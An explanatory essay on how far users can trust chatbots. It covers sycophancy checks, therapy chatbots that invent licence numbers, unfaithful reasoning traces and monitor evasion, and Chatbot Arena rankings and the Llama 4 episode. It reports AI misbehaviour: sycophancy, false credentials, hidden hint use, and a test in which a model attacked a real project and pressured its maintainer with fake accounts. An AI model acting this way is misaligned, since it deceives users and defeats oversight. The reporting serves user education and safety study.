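Users can test whether a chatbot is too agreeable by describing a dispute from their own side and then as the other person would. If the chatbot tells each side that it did nothing wrong, its approval depends at least partly on who is asking. The check takes a few minutes and requires no expertise.

In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) ran this check on 1,000 pairs of stories from the same Reddit forum. In one version of a story, a 15-year-old asks about getting angry with a mother who went out for drinks without making dinner. In the other, the mother asks whether she was wrong to go. The researchers asked for a one-word verdict, making each request three times in the consumer apps, in separate conversations, and once through the programming interface (API) that software developers use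 to reach the same models.

| Model | Cleared both sides, in the app | Cleared both sides, through the API |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 82% |

These figures limit how much a favourable verdict should raise a user's confidence. In each pair, Reddit voters had cleared one side and blamed the other. If their verdicts are right, ChatGPT-5.3 cleared the guilty party in at least 45% of pairs. Even if it also cleared every innocent party, Goldman's ratio for its approval would be at most 1 ÷ 0.45, or about 2.2. A user who was 50% confident of being in the right should therefore be at most 69% confident after getting the app's approval. For Gemini 3 Flash the limit is 83%.

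Reddit voters can misjudge who is at fault, and a fair judge who heard each story alone might sometimes clear both sides. One-word verdicts also differ from the longer replies that people usually get. The apps have changed too. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model in May 2026, while Klem and Peters were still collecting data. Still, the differences between the two columns are a good reason for users to run the check themselves, in the app they use. Researchers mostly test sycophancy through the API, which would have understated the consumer product's sycophancy for three of these four models.

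It makes sense to tell each version in a new conversation, because a chatbot that remembers the first version may work out which side the user is on. Earlier exchanges with a user also often make models more sycophantic, according to *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), and OpenAI noted that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases. It may also help to describe both people in the third person, without revealing which one is the user, and then ask who was at fault. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) cites experiments in which models were more sycophantic when users made statements instead of asking questions, and more so when they wrote in the first person.

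Some people have found similar checks on their own. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who asked the same question in different tones and saw the answers change to match. Klem and Peters tested only chatbots, so their results don't show whether users change their minds after catching a chatbot agreeing with both sides. The experiment with warning labels gives some reason to doubt that they do, although a contradiction about a user's own quarrel is more specific than a label.

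A developer could train a model to pass the test on well-known Reddit disputes, but can't prepare it for every private quarrel. To pass reliably on private quarrels, the model would have to give the same verdict whoever was asking, and whether it does is most of what the user wants to know. The model could still be consistently wrong, for instance by always siding with parents against teenagers.

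The check also works for factual questions. The man with the tablet can tell the chatbot in one conversation that he thinks the painkiller is safe to take with his tablet, and in another that he thinks it isn't. If the chatbot agrees both times, he should ignore both answers and call the pharmacist.

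## What chatbots say about themselves: false claims to be licensed therapists

In April 2025 a reporter told a chatbot on Instagram that they were severely depressed and asked about its credentials. The chatbot said it was a licensed psychologist with a doctorate and more than ten years' experience. It gave a licence number, LP94372, and suggested looking it up on a licensing board's website. 404 Media's *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists* reports that the number was invented. Most of the therapy chatbots the reporter tried over several weeks made up similar credentials when pressed. Users, including the reporter, had built them with AI Studio, a tool from Instagram's owner, Meta, for making chatbot characters.

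A chatbot's claim to be a licensed therapist is a self-report, like ChatGPT's assurance to Schwartz that his cases were real. But if the chatbot gives a licence number, a user can check it in the searchable public registers that American licensing boards keep.

In June 2025, the Consumer Federation of America, an association of non-profit consumer groups, and 21 other organisations sent state and federal authorities a complaint titled *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation*. It describes a test in which the Federation's staff made a "Trauma therapist" on Character.AI, a site where users create and talk to chatbot characters. The staff wrote in the character's description that it was unlicensed, but the chatbot still told them that it held a North Carolina licence, gave the number 5255 and named the state's social work board. The board's online register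 had nobody with that number.

Other chatbots made claims that were harder to check. Character.AI's most popular therapist, with over 46 million interactions, claimed two credentials but said its code of ethics forbade it to reveal a licence number. A Meta chatbot claimed licences in 36 jurisdictions and offered a "secure link" to the proof, but the page didn't exist. A user should treat both replies as failed checks, since a real therapist has no reason to hide a number that is already public.

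Even if a licence number is in the register, its holder may not be the person writing the messages. IBTimes UK describes a Character.AI chatbot that gave a real licence number belonging to a practising mental health professional. To check who is writing, the user would have to contact the licence holder independently. Anyone who already knows they are talking to software doesn't need to check, because no chatbot can hold a therapist's licence.

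### The companies' replies and the lawsuits

Meta added a script that made its chatbots say they weren't licensed therapists when users asked. According to 404 Media's *AI Therapy Bots Are Conducting 'Illegal Behavior,' Digital Rights Organizations Say*, chatbots unrelated to therapy then gave the scripted answer whenever someone mentioned the phrase "licensed therapist". The new answer is true, but it comes from a rule that Meta added and could remove, so it isn't evidence that the chatbots had learned anything about themselves.

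Character.AI relied on warnings. Its most popular therapist chatbot carried a notice that it was "not a real person or licensed professional", but the notice was in smaller type than the line "I'm a licensed CBT therapist" and disappeared after the first few messages. A user who saw both statements had good reason to believe the notice, because a company gains little by falsely denying that its product is qualified.

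Pennsylvania sued Character.AI's maker, Character Technologies, on 1 May 2026. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how a state investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie. He said he felt sad, empty and tired. Emilie brought up depression, offered an assessment, and said that considering medication was "within my remit as a Doctor". It also claimed to have studied at Imperial College London and to hold medical licences in Britain and Pennsylvania. The Pennsylvania licence number it gave was invalid. The state asked the court to stop the company from practising medicine unlawfully. Under Pennsylvania law, the state doesn't have to prove that anyone was harmed to get such an order.

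White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*, found that characters on five other sites also gave false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers. For some of these characters, the reporter first had to write a description of a doctor. In all these cases, testers asked leading questions, so the results show how readily chatbots make the claim but not how many people believe it. The interaction counts don't show that either, because one person can account for hundreds of interactions.

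Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Two days later, 40 attorneys general filed a notice asking that any sale include protections for users, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) notes that this notice is neither a lawsuit nor a formal objection to a sale. The states are worried about the chat records, which include private conversations about mental health, and about a buyer undoing the company's voluntary safety measures. Another company may therefore come to own the conversations of someone who trusted a chatbot's promise of secrecy in 2025.

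### What the law forbids in late 2026

California's AB 489, in force since 1 January 2026, bans AI systems from using titles or phrases that imply a health care licence. The ban covers both what a chatbot writes and its advertising. The California Board of Psychology's *Legislative Advisory* lists cease-and-desist letters and citations among the possible penalties. Each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation, so a popular chatbot that repeatedly claims to be licensed could cost its operator a lot of money. Apart from such penalties, an operator faces almost no consequences when its chatbot invents a licence number, whereas a person who invents one risks prosecution.

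Enforcement depends on somebody noticing a false claim. California's Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses several kinds of therapist, received a few complaints about AI in therapy over the past year. The examples in its *Bill Analysis* (2026) all involve human therapists using AI, such as one who used it to guide a session. The analysis covers a stricter bill, SB 903, which would have banned companies from claiming that companion chatbots provide therapy. The board warned that if a chatbot didn't name a particular profession, it would be unclear which of four boards should act. The bill passed the Senate 40–0 and the Assembly 74–1, but the governor vetoed it on 30 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026).

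Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont go further than California and ban AI therapy chatbots (Ruder 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*). Even in those states, the presence of a chatbot on a user's phone is not evidence that a regulator has approved it.

### Which self-reports a user can test

Few other self-reports have anything as convenient as a licensing register.

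| What the chatbot describes | What a user can compare it with | What stays unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Its professional licence | The public register | Who is using a real number |
| Its maker and version | The app's settings and the company's announcements | Whether that model is really answering |
| What happens to the user's data | The privacy policy | Whether the company follows the policy |
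| Why it gave an answer | The facts and sources it mentions | Whether they produced the answer |
| What it would do in some situation | What it does when the situation arises | What it will do next time |

Users can check a chatbot's claims about confidentiality against the company's privacy policy. One Meta therapy chatbot told the Consumer Federation of America's testers that their conversation was "completely confidential" and protected by law, but Meta's policies allowed the company to use the data it collected for advertising and product development. Even if the policies had promised confidentiality, users would have had to trust Meta to follow them. A privacy policy is still better evidence than a chatbot's reply, because a regulator can hold the company to it.

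A chatbot's name for itself is weaker evidence of which model it is than it looks. *Why DeepSeek's new AI model thinks it's ChatGPT* (Wiggers, 2024) describes a test in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek identified itself as ChatGPT in five of eight replies. One likely reason is that its training text contained a lot of ChatGPT's output. The app's settings are a better guide to the version, but users need technical methods to detect whether an operator has secretly swapped the model.

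### How a model gets itself wrong

A chatbot can make these errors without intending to deceive. A language model learns to continue text, and in its training text, someone introduced as a therapist usually says yes when a client asks whether they are licensed. If the client asks for the licence number, the most likely continuation is something that looks like one. The description of the character that claimed a North Carolina licence included an instruction to the contrary, but the role evidently influenced its answer more than the instruction did.

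Operators also directly shape what a chatbot says about itself. A shop can instruct a model to call itself Ava and never mention the company that made it. The operator's instructions may be the model's only source of information about its version, because developers often choose a product's name after collecting most of the training text. The model also can't check the company's servers to see how long they keep a conversation, so it can only repeat what somebody wrote about them or guess.

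A model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong in much the same way. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the rough size of the total, another worked out the last digit, and together they gave the correct answer, 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one, which also gives the right answer but wasn't the method it had used.

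### How often reasoning models mention their hints

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, measured how often a reasoning trace leaves out something that changed the answer. They gave models the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. If a model switched to the suggested option when given the hint, the hint had almost certainly affected its answer. The researchers then checked whether the trace stated that the model had used the hint.

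Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The traces that left it out were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't just a result of brevity. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on tasks where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. It learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six sets of tasks it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

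Both models are now old, and a model can easily use a one-line hint without writing anything down. Traces may be more revealing when the task is too hard to do without them. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) gave models a hidden task hard enough that they had to work through the steps in writing. The models then struggled to hide the task from a second system reading the trace, unless the researchers gave them substantial help.

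A chatbot's painkiller recommendation is closer to the one-line hint. If the man with the blood-pressure tablet has mentioned that his brother takes the same combination safely, that remark could influence the answer without appearing in the explanation. He can test this by asking again in a new conversation without mentioning his brother. Chen and colleagues used essentially the same method, which works without relying on the model's account of itself.

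### Experiments on introspection

Some self-reports do reflect what is happening inside a model. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested this at Anthropic by planting concepts in models. He recorded the internal activity that went with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added that pattern while the model was discussing something else. He told the model beforehand that he might do this, then asked whether it noticed anything. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the planted concept about 20% of the time. It almost never reported one when he hadn't planted anything.

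When a model with that record reports a planted concept, its answer is much stronger evidence than when it reports nothing. If someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a concept has been planted, a correct description of it should make them nearly certain. A reply that nothing is there should lower their estimate only to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 1), or about 44%.

Lindsey also showed that such reports can be manipulated. He put an out-of-place word into a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. When he also inserted the word's concept into the model's earlier internal activity, the model more often answered that the word was intentional and sometimes made up a reason for it. This suggests that the model's answers depended on its internal activity, and that changing this activity could make them false.

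Models may also have some knowledge of how they tend to behave. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own answers to hypothetical questions, and trained other models on the same data to predict those answers. Meta's Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. The researchers found this advantage on simple tasks, such as predicting one feature of a short answer, but not on more complex ones.

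### Calling an attack harmful and carrying it out

A correct prediction about a short answer is weak evidence that a promise about conduct is reliable. In a security test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that ran the test, says that no harm resulted and analysed the incident in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026).

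The institute replayed the situation and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the model attacked no less often. When the institute separately asked it about attacking, it often answered that this would be harmful. These answers were sound, but they were poor evidence of what the model would do during a task.

The test ran with the model's cybersecurity safeguards switched off, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary customer's chatbot would behave like this. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their output also mentioned being tested more often, which makes it harder to tell how much their behaviour has improved. For users, the contrast matters most when they let an AI system act for them, such as by giving it access to their email. Asking whether it would ever send a message without permission tests whether it can produce the right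 answer. Requiring approval before the software sends anything protects users much better, provided the operator has built that control properly.

### When self-reports deserve some weight

Perez and Long (2023) argue in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* that self-reports could help researchers investigate whether AI systems have experiences or preferences, about which there may be little other evidence. They accept that current self-reports are unreliable because models imitate what people write about themselves. They propose training models on questions about themselves that researchers can check, then testing whether the models also answer new kinds of questions accurately. They would give the models' answers more weight if those answers stayed the same across contexts and wordings, and if examining the models' internal workings supported them.

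These conditions are hard to meet, but not impossible. If a model correctly reports many things about itself that researchers already know, that is some reason to trust its reports on questions where they don't know the answer. The main difficulty is that answering those questions may require a different ability. A model that accurately reports how often it picks the first option may still be unable to tell why it recommended a medicine.

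Developers can also train models to admit misconduct. For *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI had a version of GPT-5 write a separate report after each answer, listing any instructions it had broken. The reward for the report depended only on its honesty, so admitting a violation didn't reduce the reward for the answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke the rules and failed to admit it in an average of 4.4% of all cases. Because that total includes cases where the model behaved well, the share of violations it didn't admit was higher. The method also can't reveal mistakes the model doesn't recognise.

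When a user asks an ordinary chatbot to admit what it did wrong, the answer is less useful than the reports in OpenAI's research. OpenAI's researchers could compare those reports with what the model had done, and they set the reward to favour honesty. The man with the tablet can't do either. If he asks whether the chatbot made up its warning about painkillers, a sycophantic model may apologise and withdraw a correct warning.

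## Public rankings: Chatbot Arena and Llama 4

Other people's experience of a chatbot is usually better evidence than the chatbot's account of itself. The best-known source of such evidence is Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by visitors' votes. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023, and a company now runs it under the name Arena. According to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite its rankings when they launch models. Many people therefore see the results without visiting the site.

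A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a question and gets two answers side by side, from "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation for as long as they like before voting for A, for B, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that this stops anyone from favouring a model because of its reputation. Anyone can take part, and each vote is a small, direct check of which answer the visitor prefers. But the site picks the pairs, so a visitor can't use blind votes to compare two particular chatbots.

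### From votes to scores

Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the *Bradley-Terry model*, a statistical method from 1952 that estimates competitors' strengths from the results of paired contests. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, give the formula for the chance that model A beats model B:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − a)),

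where a and b are the two models' strengths. Software finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. It can compare two models that have never met, as long as other models' results connect them. This assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C.

The site converts the strengths to a scale like chess ratings, where the chance of winning is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−lead ÷ 400)). A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of contests that don't end in a tie, and one with a 20-point lead should win 53%. Someone who switched to a chatbot with a 20-point lead would hardly notice the difference.

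Only the gaps between scores matter, because adding 500 points to every score would leave the predictions unchanged. A score therefore doesn't show how often a model is right, and a model could rank first while getting half its medical answers wrong if every other model on the site did too.

Chiang and colleagues tested the quality of the votes by asking graduate students to judge a sample of past contests. The students didn't know which models had written the answers, and they spent three to five minutes on each contest, checking facts with a search engine. Visitors agreed with individual students 73–83% of the time, while the students agreed with each other 79–90% of the time. The researchers attributed most of the difference to visitors making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. The votes were therefore a reasonable guide to what a more careful reader would prefer, at least for the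 early models tested.

An overall score can still hide large differences between subjects. In another test by Chiang and colleagues, judged by an AI system, GPT-4 beat one of Meta's Llama 2 models in 97% of contests about game programming but only 53% of those about film recommendations. The researchers also expected most of their voters to be hobbyists and AI researchers, so the man with the blood-pressure tablet has no reason to think the voters' questions resemble his.

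### Llama 4 and its experimental version

In April 2025 Meta released the Llama 4 models. In its launch announcement, which Willison quotes, Meta promoted Llama 4 Maverick partly by citing the score of "an experimental chat version", which had placed second on the site, then called LMArena, with 1417. The Maverick model that people could download was a different version, and it placed 32nd when the site ranked it a few days later.

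The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that testers noticed Maverick did worse elsewhere than on LMArena. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. In these, its answers were consistently longer than its rivals', with more formatting and frequent emoticons. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta's head of generative AI denied a separate accusation that the company had trained its models on test questions.

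heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the site's rules didn't expressly forbid customised versions. Meta had also put the word "Experimental" in the model's name, but it hadn't said that the result didn't apply to the model it was giving away. Once the contests were published, an ordinary user could have read them and seen the difference in style. Before that, users had little evidence beyond the model's name and one phrase in the announcement.

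The released model was probably better than its fall to 32nd place suggests. The Decoder points out that the scores were often very close, and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model may also rank low because it writes plainly.

### How much style affects the vote

Arena researchers Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang had already measured the effect of style in 2024, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. They added four features to the Bradley-Terry calculation: an answer's length and its numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. In effect, each feature gets its own strength. If long answers tend to win whichever model writes them, the calculation attributes those wins to length rather than to the model.

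They compared the lengths of two answers by dividing the difference by the combined length. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. Length mattered much more than the other features. With these adjustments, which Arena calls *style control*, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially. The experimental Llama 4 fell from second place to fifth.

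Style control can correct too much or too little. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some long answers are better, for example because they work through a problem step by step, and the adjustment may take away credit those answers deserve. The adjustment also can't account for features that nobody has measured. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone. A model can also win votes through sycophancy, which is harder to measure than the number of headings.

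Voters may even prefer a well-presented wrong answer to a correct but plain one. *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that people and AI judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Scoring accuracy separately from other qualities noticeably improved the AI judges' ratings, but not significantly those from crowds. Voters can't mark down an answer for being wrong if they don't know it is, even when asked to score accuracy separately.

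### Private variants and lucky scores

Besides customising a model for voters, a developer can get a high rank by entering many versions privately and publishing the best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of two million contests and found that Meta had 27 private variants on the site in the run-up to Llama 4, or 43 including those in the site's separate ranking for models that handle images. Google had ten private variants and academic laboratories had none. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking.

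Publishing only the best score inflates it even if the variants are all equally good. Each score contains some random error because it depends on a limited number of votes. If the errors are independent and follow a normal curve, the best of 27 equally good variants will typically score about two standard deviations above its true level. The excess is about 1.5 standard deviations with ten variants and 2.2 with 50, so a developer gets most of the benefit from the first few.

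Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, or a standard deviation of about 10. The best of 27 equally good variants would therefore score about 20 points too high. That could lift a model several places in a crowded ranking, although a 20-point lead corresponds to only a 53% chance of beating the lower-scored model.

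Arena replied that the two scores were within the expected margin of error. This is correct, but ordinary error is enough to produce the selection effect. Arena estimated that a developer who tested 50 variants would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain would disappear as new votes came in. Four times as many votes would halve the error.

Singh and colleagues' simulations suggested larger gains, but their paper gives about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another, which is inconsistent. Arena objected that the result depended on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. This is a fair objection to the figures, but it doesn't refute the argument that selection inflates scores.

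In practice a developer's variants do differ in quality, so the winner's lead comes partly from quality and partly from luck. If the variants' true scores and the measurement errors each have a standard deviation of 10 points, the measured scores will have a standard deviation of about 14. The best of 27 variants will then score about 28 points above the average, with half of that lead due to quality. New votes will gradually remove the half due to luck. Arena considers the other half a benefit, since testing helps developers find their best models.

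This defence is reasonable if users get the winning variant and voters prefer it for good reasons. Neither condition clearly held for Llama 4. A lucky gain of about 20 points is unlikely to explain a fall from second place to 32nd, so Meta's customisation was probably the main cause.

Developers may also gain from the data they collect on the site. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%. To test the effect of such data, they trained a model on different mixtures of examples. When the share from the site rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little improvement on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how many more votes the model would have won from people. Still, the result suggests that a model can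 get much better at the kind of question a ranking uses without getting much better in general.

Arena also accused the researchers of undercounting open models, saying that these made up 40.9% of the ranking's contests, not 8.8%. Much of this dispute is about definitions, because Singh and colleagues' 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. They attributed another 29.7% to models that people can download but whose makers keep other parts private. The two groups total 38.5%, which is close to Arena's figure.

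### Arena's rules and owners in late 2026

Arena has since changed its rules to prevent what Meta did. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer who wants a public score before a model's release must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. If the released model turns out to be different, Arena removes the model from the ranking until it has been retested. An earlier version of the rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), allowed developers to choose the standing instructions for a public model under test, but the current version doesn't include that permission.

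Developers may still test several variants privately and withdraw any of them, and Arena shares the results only with the developer. If a privately tested model is later released, its score counts as preliminary until the model has received "enough fresh votes". In its 2025 reply, Arena promised to wait for 2,000 new votes, but only if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once. The new rule covers more models but doesn't specify a number of votes. A user who sees a high score in an advertisement can check the site for the preliminary label, but can't find out how many unpublished variants the developer tested.

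Chatbot Arena's founders turned the research project into a company in April 2025, and in September it began selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. By June 2026 these sales were bringing in money at a rate of $100 million a year, though The Next Web notes that customers pay according to use, so the income may not recur. In October 2026 investors put in another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Arena (2026) reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

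Arena therefore earns money from some of the companies it ranks. This gives it a reason to please them, but also a reason to protect its reputation, since a ranking that nobody believed would be worth little to them. Arena has published its ranking software and a fraction of its votes, so specialists can recalculate part of the results. An ordinary user has to rely on those specialists for that check, and on Arena for the votes it keeps private.

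### Ratings, reviews and blind spots

App-store ratings don't use blind voting and are often an even weaker measure of accuracy than Chatbot Arena rankings. People give a chatbot's app five stars because it is quick, pleasant and doesn't crash. Few know whether its medical answers were right, and some may have rated a model that the company has since replaced.

Sellers can also buy reviews. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) tracked the ratings and sales of products whose Amazon sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. Buying reviews raised a product's average rating for a short time and increased its sales. After the sellers stopped, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for newer products. This suggests that the sellers who bought reviews mostly sold poor products.

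Real customers corrected those ratings because they could tell when a product was bad. This would work much less well for a chatbot that gives wrong advice about medicines, since most of its users never find out that the advice was wrong. A US Federal Trade Commission rule, in force since October 2024, bans businesses from buying or selling fake reviews, including ones written by AI. Businesses that knowingly break it can face civil penalties. The rule doesn't cover sincere five-star reviews from people who didn't notice the mistakes.

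Having many votes helps when voters make different mistakes. If each of 101 people independently has a 60% chance of picking the more accurate of two answers, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if the less accurate answer is longer and better presented, each person's chance may fall to 45%. The majority of 101 people will then be right only about 16% of the time, and the majority of 1,001 almost never. Arena's 82 million votes make its scores very precise, but they don't correct for a preference that most voters share.

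### When a brand has something to lose

A brand name's value as evidence depends less on votes than on what the company would lose by disappointing its customers. A company might save $1 million by skipping some safety tests but lose $20 million in sales if customers found out. If the chance of discovery is 50%, skipping the tests costs it $10 million on average, so it has a strong reason to run them. If the chance is only 2%, the expected cost is $400,000, and a company that cared only about profit would skip them. So a brand can be good evidence that an app will bill customers correctly but poor evidence that it will get a rare drug interaction right.

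Waymo's reputation for avoiding crashes is informative by this standard, because outsiders see the crashes and a regulator can take its cars off the road. Llama 4 also met part of the standard, because developers could download the released model and compare it with the advertised one, and they found the difference within days. Most people use chatbots that run on a company's servers, where the company can change the model without changing its name. A well-known company would suffer if a fault in its chatbot became public, but its fame doesn't make the fault easier for these users to find.

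## Certification seals: from TRUSTe to labels on AI systems

When customers can't find a product's faults, its maker loses little by leaving them in. A certification seal can address this problem. Someone with more access and expertise than the customer examines the product, and the maker is allowed to display the seal if it passes. The customer then relies on the certifier instead of the maker, which helps only if trustworthy products carry the seal more often than untrustworthy ones.

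It is hard to test whether a seal identifies trustworthy products, because a researcher has to find out which products are trustworthy without relying on the seal. Seals on AI systems are still new and rare, so the best evidence comes from websites in the 2000s, many of which displayed a privacy seal from an organisation called TRUSTe. Microsoft and eBay had the seal, as did many little-known sites. To get it, a site had to disclose what it did with personal data and take part in TRUSTe's complaints procedure.

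### How Edelman tested the TRUSTe seal

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, examined about half a million of the most popular websites, as listed by a large American internet provider. He compared TRUSTe's published member list with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software automatically tested websites for problems that ordinary users mostly couldn't see for themselves. The software entered a new email address into each form it found, then counted the messages that address received. It also installed the programs that sites offered, each on a separate virtual computer, and scanned for spyware. SiteAdvisor also tested for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to bad sites.

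Edelman ran the same comparison for BBBOnLine, a privacy seal from the Better Business Bureau, an American network that handles complaints about businesses.

| Sites | Passed SiteAdvisor's tests | Failed | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without it | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

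If TRUSTe's members had failed at the same rate as other sites, about 23 of them would have failed instead of 50. The seal appeared on 0.17% of the sites that passed and 0.38% of those that failed. Goldman's ratio for the seal is the first figure divided by the second, or about 0.45.

A user who saw the seal should therefore have multiplied their odds that the site was trustworthy (the chance that it was divided by the chance that it wasn't) by about 0.45. Someone who had thought a site 50% likely to be trustworthy should have lowered that to 31%. For a typical popular site, the odds should have fallen from about 39 to 1 to about 17 to 1. Nearly 95% of the certified sites were still trustworthy, so the seal was only a mild warning.

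Sites with TRUSTe's seal were still more likely to fail when Edelman looked only at sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms. He checked this because TRUSTe's members might run more complicated sites, which would give SiteAdvisor more to find fault with. The result also held after he allowed for a site's popularity and for whether its address ended in .com or .org. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which gave him an interest in its ratings.

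The evidence in favour of BBBOnLine is much weaker than the evidence against TRUSTe, because it rests on only three failures. At a failure rate of 2.5%, 287 sites would produce about seven failures on average, and three or fewer would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Among the sites with downloads or forms, the published estimate is unfavourable to BBBOnLine, although Edelman's text says the advantage holds there too. Neither estimate is statistically significant. BBBOnLine may have been a useful seal, but these figures don't establish that it was.

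### Why untrustworthy sites could get the seal

Economists call this pattern *adverse selection*, in which the sellers most eager to take up an offer are those whose hidden qualities are worst. A site that planned to send its visitors a lot of junk mail had much to gain from a seal that made them feel safe, and TRUSTe did little to stop it from getting one.

TRUSTe's standards were low. Some of its rules repeated what American law already required, such as letting people unsubscribe from emails. It did not limit how many emails a site could send or prohibit bundling spyware with downloads. Sites largely assessed themselves. TRUSTe charged them up to $7,999 a year for the seal and earned nothing from those it rejected.

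TRUSTe also rarely revoked a seal. Edelman cites a report of two revocations in ten years. TRUSTe's own records showed 3,416 user complaints since January 2003, and it judged that none required a member to change anything. Its terms and conditions prohibited users from relying on its certifications.

BBBOnLine was stricter. An applicant had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and meet about three dozen privacy rules. The checks were slow. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applications, and it later closed the programme to new applicants. A careful certifier may certify so few sites that most users never see its seal, and users can then infer almost nothing from its absence on a site.

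Edelman suggests that sites kept paying for a worthless seal because many users were slow to learn to ignore it. If the first members are respectable, the seal gains a good reputation, and worse sites can profit from it for years. TRUSTe's membership lists fit this account loosely. None of its 61 members in July 1998 failed SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. (This rate is lower than the 5.4% figure apparently because it covers all the members, including less popular sites.) But a group of 61 sites with a true failure rate of 2.5% would have no failures about a fifth of the time. Edelman also had to assume that sites which behaved badly when SiteAdvisor tested them had always done so.

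Site owners could also learn about a seal's effects much more easily than visitors could. An owner could show the seal to only some visitors and see within weeks whether it brought in more registrations. Visitors who started getting junk mail often couldn't tell which site had passed on their address, let alone whether sites with seals were worse than average.

### TRUSTe's reply and the 2014 settlement

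TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings when Edelman published an early version. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. It also said that complaints had led to severe sanctions, including its public termination of Gratis Internet, a company that offered free gifts. But Edelman reports that TRUSTe had investigated Gratis in 2004 and cleared it, and that New York's attorney general later found that the company had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users.

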